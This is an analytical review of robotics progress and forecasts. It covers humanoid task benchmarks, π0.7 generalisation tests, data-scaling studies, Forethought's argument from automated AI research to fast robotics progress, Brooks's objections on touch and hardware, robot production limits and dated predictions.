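Rivière and Denain identify transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, as the main bottleneck. Developers rarely demonstrate it, and they advise readers not to assume it. Laundry and tidying are the main exceptions among household tasks. For example, one of Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

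A robot can be commercially useful even if its skills don't transfer well to new settings, provided its owner controls the workplace. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. But commercial clients' towels are nearly identical, unlike a family's laundry. According to the review, speed matters less. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work for 20 hours a day or while the owner is out.

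The grades are based largely on company demonstrations and interviews, and they depend on how strictly the reviewers define each task. Cooking, for instance, gets the lowest grade partly because the robot must also learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A single review can't measure the pace of progress, but these definitions are specific enough that someone could apply them again each year.

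### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of everyday challenges for robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. He demonstrated the challenges himself. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he had thought home robots were 15 years away.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt three months later. Its robots completed the gold task in three categories (going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan) and the silver task in the other two. Average progress, which includes partial credit, was 72 per cent, compared with a success rate of 52 per cent. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about 2.5 times as long as a person to make a peanut butter sandwich,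 five times as long to use a key and twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

Most tasks took less than nine hours of new data. To measure how much earlier robot training helped, the company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision–language model, which completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 per cent progress. Pretraining on other robot tasks therefore made a large difference, but the robot still needed practice data for each challenge. The demonstrations with a key, for example, didn't test the robot on unfamiliar locks.

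The contest also measures when a task becomes possible rather than how reliably a robot can do it, because an entrant can win with one uncut video. A robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Benjie Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly all the first challenges within three months, about 15 months sooner than he had expected. His harder second list, from January 2026, includes catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, sorting a hand of cards and putting a cover on a duvet. The rules allow robots ten times as long as a person takes, which is 46 minutes for the duvet. Four challenges from the first list also remained open, including peeling an orange without a tool.

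Holson's post names no winners for the second list, but robots have since made partial progress on it. Making a bed may be the closest to solved, since a Physical Intelligence robot had already made beds in unfamiliar homes. However, Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. The company's newer model, π0.7, can replace the bag in a bin, but Holson's trash task also involves a door, steps or a ramp, a gate and wheeling the outdoor bin to the kerb. Hammering still looked difficult in August, when Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids at a separate competition struggled to hammer nails.

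### Testing π0.7 on tasks it hadn't practised

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026 and tested it on tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data. The technical paper, *π0.7* (2026), reports success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90 per cent on familiar ones.

In one test, the model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators steering the same arms through the task for the first time. The model changed its technique to suit the new arms, gripping the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle.

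Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was harder. Physical Intelligence's company post *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made several false starts and didn't finish when given only a general instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to prompt the robot, which could then do the task without a person.

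How new the task was is debatable. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with a recording from the public DROID dataset. The company considers these quite different from the test. The Decoder points out that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The paper acknowledges that its dataset is too large to establish which tasks the model has never seen.

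The wording of instructions can also change the result. BusinessGhana quotes a company researcher as saying that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised this to 95 per cent. The robot evidently had the necessary skills, but somebody had to use the test task itself to find the right wording, so a stricter test would fix the wording in advance.

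The company also tested π0.7 and two predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, on 14 sets of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π0.7 followed significantly more of the instructions. The test is close to what a forecaster needs because it gave the models the same tasks in unfamiliar places, but the company that built the models also chose the tasks.

### How performance grows with data

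Scaling studies measure how performance changes as a developer adds data. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

The researchers trained policies on data from 1 to 32 places, each with a different object, and tested them in eight new places with two new objects each. Testers gave partial credit, and the researchers chose at random which policy ran next to reduce bias. If S is the score, with a maximum of 1, and N is the number of place–object pairs, the results roughly followed

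1 − S = β × N^α

where β and α are constants fitted to the data and α is negative. Variety mattered much more than repetition. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair. Policies trained this way succeeded 85 to 92.5 per cent of the time on four tasks, including two that the researchers hadn't used to find the formula.

For the mouse task, the formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the researchers had. They did not test this prediction. They fitted the formula to only six points and assumed that enough data would remove every error. If the gripper or camera causes some failures, the score could stop rising before 0.99. The researchers also trained a separate policy for each task, so their results can't show how much data a robot needs to learn new tasks.

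Physical Intelligence tested the effect of task variety by training versions of π0.7 with a fifth of the data removed. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. But in Ai2's MolmoBot experiments, adding more simulated environments helped little, so the value of variety probably depends on what varies and how realistic it is.

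Generalist makes broader claims. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, presents scaling laws for models trained on many tasks. The company later wrote that it was the first to show such laws in robotics, although the Tsinghua team had reported its power law a year earlier. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, GEN-0 showed that more pretraining data and computation improve "post-training performance", which could mean either success on real robots or accuracy in predicting recorded actions. The difference matters because the Tsinghua team found that prediction error often didn't correlate with real-world performance.

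Machine Heart reports that Generalist's average success rate rose from 64 per cent with GEN-0 to 99 per cent with GEN-1. These are company figures, and comparing two products doesn't separate the effect of data from the effects of other changes. The Robot Report adds that GEN-1 can't solve every task and that, according to Generalist, some jobs need a success rate above 99 per cent. Most recently, the company claimed that GEN-1.5 can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, though it was still running a waiting list for access.

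Dataset sizes are a poor substitute for measured ability, because the recordings differ so much.

| Collection or model | Amount of data | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million episodes | 22 types of robot |
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | Real robots |
| LingVLA | 20,000 hours | Real robots |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | People wearing sensor-equipped pincers |
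| MolmoBot | 5,704 hours | Simulated robots |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 hours | Video of people |

### Series that track robots over time

For language models, METR estimates a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. None of the robotics series below provides an equivalent, and human completion time would be a questionable measure of difficulty for physical tasks. Delivery robots already travel 500 metres or more to paying customers, but using an unfamiliar key, which takes a person a few seconds, is still a laboratory problem.

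Running times provide the clearest yearly series. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the fastest robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, according to Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology. Both that time and the 8.86 seconds mentioned earlier are less than half the best robot's time a year before, but sprinting is a poor measure of how well a robot uses its hands. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) reports that the event also covered nine practical areas, including household and industrial work. Results in these areas could become a more useful series if the organisers keep the tasks and scoring the same.

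RoboArena, a shared testing service, compares object-handling policies on real robots. Testers at seven institutions run two policies without knowing which is which and choose the better one. The results produce a ranking, which can't show how much robots have improved overall because it would stay the same if every policy improved equally. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes attempts to game the system, in which some teams volunteered to test policies but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations.

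Anthropic has compared older and newer language models as supervisors of a vision–language–action policy. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Most still made the robot perform worse than it did unsupervised, though the strongest ones helped on tasks the policy couldn't do alone. The comparison measures how well language models can direct a robot whose underlying skills stay the same.

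## The argument from digital loops to fast progress in robotics

Many forecasts of fast progress in robotics start from a loop in software. In its essay of 8 September 2026, Forethought argues that AI systems could first speed up AI research inside a data centre and then quickly learn most real-world work. Applied to robots, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research and then speed it up.
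2. Their research produces a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person to learn a new task.
3. The algorithm also works on physical tasks, because learning algorithms transfer between domains even though trained networks often don't.
4. People can gather the real-world data it still needs within months.
5. Manufacturers can then build and deploy capable robots quickly.

Forethought's essay argues for the first four premises, but a conclusion about robots also depends on the fifth. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33 per cent. Robots could also improve quickly in other ways, such as through ordinary data collection, so a false premise wouldn't prove that progress will be slow.

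Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: quantity, quality and coverage. A robot developer that lacks quantity needs more recordings like the ones it has, such as more towel folding. A developer that lacks quality needs recordings of better folding. A developer that lacks coverage has no recordings of the skill, such as operating a particular factory machine. Forethought expects coverage to be the main shortage when AI systems move from research to other work.

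### Automating AI research

Forethought's argument starts from the point when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. Nobody has reported reaching this point, and Forethought acknowledges that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose what to try next.

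Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow the process. AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating projects, running large computing clusters and making chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. In his view, a more efficient learner can't solve the problem, because it still has no data to learn from.

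Forethought replies that AI companies do this work themselves, so they can study each failure, write tests for it and ask their own experts for help. That is convincing for skills used inside the laboratory. Chip-making is also less relevant than Reed suggests, because the first premise concerns better software on a roughly fixed supply of computation. His objection is stronger for research judgement. If it takes six months to find out whether a project was a good idea, even an efficient learner has to wait that long.

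Forethought raises two more difficulties. Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of documents about them, but no such documents will exist for a method that an AI system has just invented. Data quality also becomes harder to improve once models surpass the best human experts.

Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 9 months, and each is still faster than the last. But the acceleration could disappear if later advances were delayed by a larger proportion. If the three took 1.5, 2 and 3 times as long as expected, for example, each would take 18 months. Forethought has not measured the overall delay, but it would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the length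 of the whole process.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

People show that efficient learning is possible. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what the robotaxi company Waymo needed. But a 16-year-old has already spent some 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances, so the driving lessons are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. Robots may therefore be less far behind than the comparison suggests. Physical Intelligence's robots needed less than nine hours of new data for most of their Olympics tasks, though they succeeded only about half the time.

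A comment on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a reason to doubt that years of seeing explain why humans learn so efficiently. Vision probably supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. This supports Forethought's view that the brain's learning method matters more than the amount of data. It is weaker evidence that robots can learn from video, because blind people learn to use their hands largely through touch.

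Dwarkesh Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects AI systems to need huge numbers of expert examples in every field, because reinforcement learning works only if a model already has some chance of succeeding. Forethought replies that this describes today's algorithms, which AI researchers would replace. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the premise depend on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, so present-day results can't confirm it.

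Forethought suggests four ways to get one:

- Better methods could train a model from scratch on less data.
- A model could learn new tasks from its prompt, which already takes far fewer examples than training does. Forethought thinks this would require models that store their working thoughts as something richer than words.
- A model could expand a small set of real recordings into a larger set of synthetic ones.
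- Automated researchers could search for an entirely different approach.

Forethought is unsure whether the first route would be enough, and says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved over time. The best method in the megadoc experiments worked as well as having 1.8 times as much text, so closing a thousandfold gap would take about 12 improvements of that size, with their effects multiplying. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at finding new approaches, which the fourth route requires.

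### Whether learning algorithms transfer

AlphaZero is Forethought's clearest example of transfer. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same training procedure produced superhuman players of both. However, both games have exact rules, a fully visible board, a definite result and unlimited practice. A robot wiping a pan has neither exact rules for how the sponge behaves nor unlimited practice. AlphaZero therefore shows that an algorithm can transfer between problems of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can work without a perfect simulator.

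Researchers developed the transformer, the network design used in most language models, for text, and it now also works with images, sound and robot movements. But developers still had to collect large amounts of data for each new use. A design can work in a new domain without being efficient there, and Forethought's argument holds only if the efficiency transfers too.

Roboticists have already adopted many methods from language modelling, including transformers, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning. These methods have helped robots a great deal, which supports the third premise. Yet robots still lag far behind language models, so transfer alone hasn't been enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, an unusually efficient algorithm, and the fourth, enough suitable data.

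Forethought also points out that human brains evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can use them to study string theory. This is striking evidence that a learning method can go far beyond its original purpose. However, it shows transfer from physical to abstract tasks, whereas an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer from abstract tasks to physical ones. Evolution had also shaped hands, reflexes and the sense of touch long before anyone studied physics.

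Developers would have an advantage over evolution because they could test for transfer deliberately. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on maths and programming, then trying it on computer games, specialised accounting software and a few physical tasks. Success on the physical tasks would be strong evidence of transfer to robotics. Success on the digital tasks would be weaker evidence, since software is usually easy to reset and gives an exact record of what happened.

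Rodney Brooks raises a different objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid companies for investment. He argues that earlier successes in machine learning relied on people preparing the data to suit each field. Speech systems divide sound into frequency bands, and language models divide text into tokens. People have no comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

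Automated researchers might invent a format for touch data, since designing data formats is the kind of work they would do under the first premise, but they would still need touch recordings to test it on. A reader of Brooks's essay also pointed out that sceptics once thought a model couldn't master language without experiencing the things that words describe. The reader acknowledged, however, that models managed this because they had internet-scale text, and that no such collection exists for dexterity.

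### The comparison with self-driving cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as a warning. According to Transformer's summary of their case study, the cars developed in a similar way to AlphaZero's self-play, but this took decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems slowed each round.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks writes that he attended a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987 and first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. He adds that by August 2026 Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That is nearly 40 years after 1987, but most of those years came before modern deep learning, so the 14 years from 2012 are probably a fairer comparison for today's robots.

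Waymo's cars also still get help from people. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the delays helped block streets. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times, in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, that staff can choose between possible paths but can't drive the car remotely. A robot business could use the same arrangement, though the cost of staff would limit its labour savings.

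Forethought can reply that a learner as efficient as a teenager would have needed far fewer miles, but that efficiency would not shorten the safety testing. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a robot injures someone no more than once in 100,000 hours. The developer needs about 300,000 hours without an injury, however the robot learned its skills. With 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day, the test takes 15 days. With 10 robots, it takes more than four years. A large fleet can therefore speed up testing, but the developer has to build the fleet first and may have to repeat the test after a major update.

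The comparison with self-driving cars also matters more for jobs where a mistake can injure someone, such as lifting an elderly person. A robot that drops a towel can try again, so towel folding could spread much faster than self-driving cars did, even if personal care takes longer.

### A thousand people with cameras

For each job, Forethought imagines 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which it says would give an AI system 300 years of experience. At 40 hours a week, the recordings would last

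1,000 × 17.3 × 40 ≈ 690,000 hours

That is 79 years of continuous video, or about 330 working years, so Forethought's figure is right if a year of experience means a year in a job.

Either way, the collection would be large by robotics standards, with about 69 times as many hours as the real robot data behind π0.5 and 15 times as many as the human video behind DreamDojo. Recording 1,000 different jobs this way would involve a million people, which is expensive but possible. However, Generalist's GEN-1 already draws on a collection of similar size and still can't do every task, so the plan depends on a much better learning algorithm as well as the recordings.

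Rare events would still be a problem. If a machine jams dangerously once in 10,000 working hours, the recordings should contain about 69 examples. If it happens once in a million hours, there is an even chance they contain none. Four months is also too short to show a full year of a gardener's or roofer's work.

A bigger weakness for robotics is that the cameras don't record touch. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure-sensitive nerve endings. Adding more video wouldn't supply the missing touch data.

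The experiment doesn't show that fine touch is essential, since she eventually lit the match. She could still see the match and sense the forces in her muscles, but she had learned the skill with normal touch. Another reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Touch probably matters most when the hand hides the object or a small error in force causes damage. Robots can do some other jobs without it, especially when slow work is acceptable.

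Better recording equipment could fill part of the gap. Qin and colleagues used sensor gloves to capture 100 hours of touch, which 1,000 workers could match in six minutes if they all had gloves that survived ordinary work. Brooks also describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Either method would need more preparation than handing out head cameras, so Forethought's four months would begin only after somebody had designed and manufactured the equipment.

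Some knowledge is also local. For example, a robot that helps nursing home residents has to know whether a hitch in someone's stride is normal for them (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). Forethought accepts that an AI system would learn such things more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job. Transformer reports Reed's view that even cameras on every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wouldn't be enough at first. Reed expects that collecting the data would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and such setbacks would add up to several years. This estimate is plausible for chip-making but probably too pessimistic for tasks such as sorting parcels, where a robot can quickly see whether it succeeded.

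Companies may also refuse to share recordings that reveal how they work. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices for the data or train a separate model that only the company supplying it can use. It acknowledges that managers may not trust such a deal and that employees may resist being replaced. Separate models would also learn more slowly, because they couldn't combine data from competing firms. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, since a firm that refuses could lose business to one that agrees. That pressure is much weaker in public hospitals and private homes.

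### Hands, wear and safety

Even a perfect policy can't make a hand dexterous if the hand is weak or has little sense of touch. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Newman says that some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways and that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but that none of those sensors can withstand heavy use. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

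Better software can compensate for some of this. Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, and many warehouse jobs don't need fingers. A new algorithm could also improve existing robots. If recent growth rates held, manufacturers made about two million robot arms between 2022 and 2025, although many would need cameras or new grippers to do more varied work.

Hardware costs can fall too. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, notes that smartphones made cameras and motion sensors cheap, and that electric scooters did the same for powerful motors. But he doesn't expect the exponential gains seen in computing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that robots that lift ordinary loads might eventually cost about a quarter as much. This could be too cautious, since Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90 per cent less than the American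 company Boston Dynamics. However, the cheapest models don't do the same work as the expensive ones, so not all of the price difference reflects progress.

Walking robots also create a safety problem. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one, because its motors can swing its legs violently as it tries to recover from a fall. He estimates that doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its energy by eight, in line with its mass. In a simple fall, however, the energy released rises sixteenfold, because it equals mass × gravity × height and the robot's centre of mass is also twice as high. An emergency stop that cuts the power may itself make a balancing robot fall.

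Manufacturers can make the robot lighter, give it wheels or keep people out of its work area. But a light robot can't support an elderly person, wheels can't climb most stairs, and a separate work area rules out many of the jobs that make the human shape attractive. These limits apply mainly to walking humanoids and would delay a fixed arm in a factory much less.

### How fast factories could make robots

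In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that developers have solved the problem of robot skill. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual work. The last two columns show yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable in 2030 | Plausible in 2030 |
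|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because the starting number was tiny and customers bought most of the robots for research or marketing. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is no obstacle, and usually at least two years in the West.

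The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could increase reducer output 10 to 30 times under extreme demand. Robots with complex hands would need many more reducers, though smaller ones.

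Building ten million humanoids a year would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would add little to the world's workforce, because billions of people do physical work. Suppose each robot works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and takes three times as long as a person to do a task. Each would then do about 47 hours of human work a week, so a year's production would replace about 12 million full-time workers.

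Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and leave out robots that help build more robots. Both assumptions may make their estimates too low if the first four premises are true. But robots can speed up construction only after factories have made many of them, so the first few years would probably depend on existing factories and suppliers.

### Deployment times and dated forecasts

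Building a robot is also a separate task from changing a business to use it. In his 2026 essay on time scales, Brooks estimates that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and technologies take more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy. When a reader suggested that these periods were shrinking, he dismissed this as the mistake of thinking "this time is different". His reply doesn't settle the question, because his historical examples don't include AI systems that could themselves help redesign the business.

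SpaceX's Falcon 9 is another example of hardware spreading quickly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calculates that its launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which he calls very fast for a complex technology and says he didn't foresee. At that rate, launches doubled about every 26 months. This is much slower than the recent growth in humanoids, but the rocket was already doing useful work.

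| Source | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a humanoid company, as reported by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of US households | By 2030 |
| Reader of Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics | A humanoid safe enough to work beside people in industry | Within 24 months, or about late 2027 |
| Forethought | AI learns to automate most work in competitive industries | Within a year of the software loop, with no calendar date |
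| Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* | A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 |
| Brooks | A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| Brooks | Robots in use remain far less dexterous than people | Beyond 2036 |

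The household forecast is very hard to reconcile with the production estimates. Ten per cent of US households is about 13 million homes. If yearly humanoid output grew smoothly from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030, factories worldwide would make only about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years. The forecast for industrial safety is more modest and easier to check.

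Brooks published dated predictions in 2018 and has reviewed them every year since, which gives him a longer public record than most forecasters in this field. He says the predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But he scores them himself, and in many of them he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year. Such a prediction can come true even if he badly underestimates how long the technology will take.

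Brooks's judgments of his robotaxi predictions depend heavily on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many passengers would say Waymo already does. Brooks disagrees because people assist the cars and because one did not take him all the way home. However, he accepted Waymo's level of assistance when judging a separate prediction that such services wouldn't reach 50 large cities before 2028.

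The Humanoid Olympics, Holson's list of tasks for robots, are another reason for caution about forecasts of slow progress. Brooks used the list to illustrate how far robots were from human dexterity, and three months later Physical Intelligence's robots completed a task in every category. Those robots were slow and often failed, so their results don't disprove his forecast about robots in everyday use. Forethought has no comparable record of forecasts about robots, and its prediction can't be shown wrong until the software loop has happened.

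### Evidence that would change the forecast

The most useful evidence would come from testing a new learning algorithm on robots after developing it entirely on digital tasks. Researchers could give it and the best existing method the same recordings of 20 unfamiliar tasks, with the objects and instructions fixed in advance. If the new algorithm needed a tenth as much data to reach the same success rate, the second and third premises would become much more believable. The case for fast progress would be much weaker if AI systems came to do most AI research but the data needed for each new robot task hardly fell.

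A trial of Forethought's recording plan would also help, and it could start before there is a software loop. A developer could record 1,000 people doing one physical job, some with only head cameras and some with touch sensors as well, and train robots on each set of data. Good results from the cameras alone would undermine Brooks's main objection. If only the touch data worked, or neither set did, four months would look far too short.

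The clearest hardware sign of faster progress would be a sensitive, jointed hand that lasts a year in a factory. Repeat orders from customers who use humanoids for ordinary work would be stronger evidence than total sales, which include robots bought for research and display. A drop in the number of remote helpers per robot would also be good evidence, because a company can deploy thousands of robots while people still do much of the difficult work.
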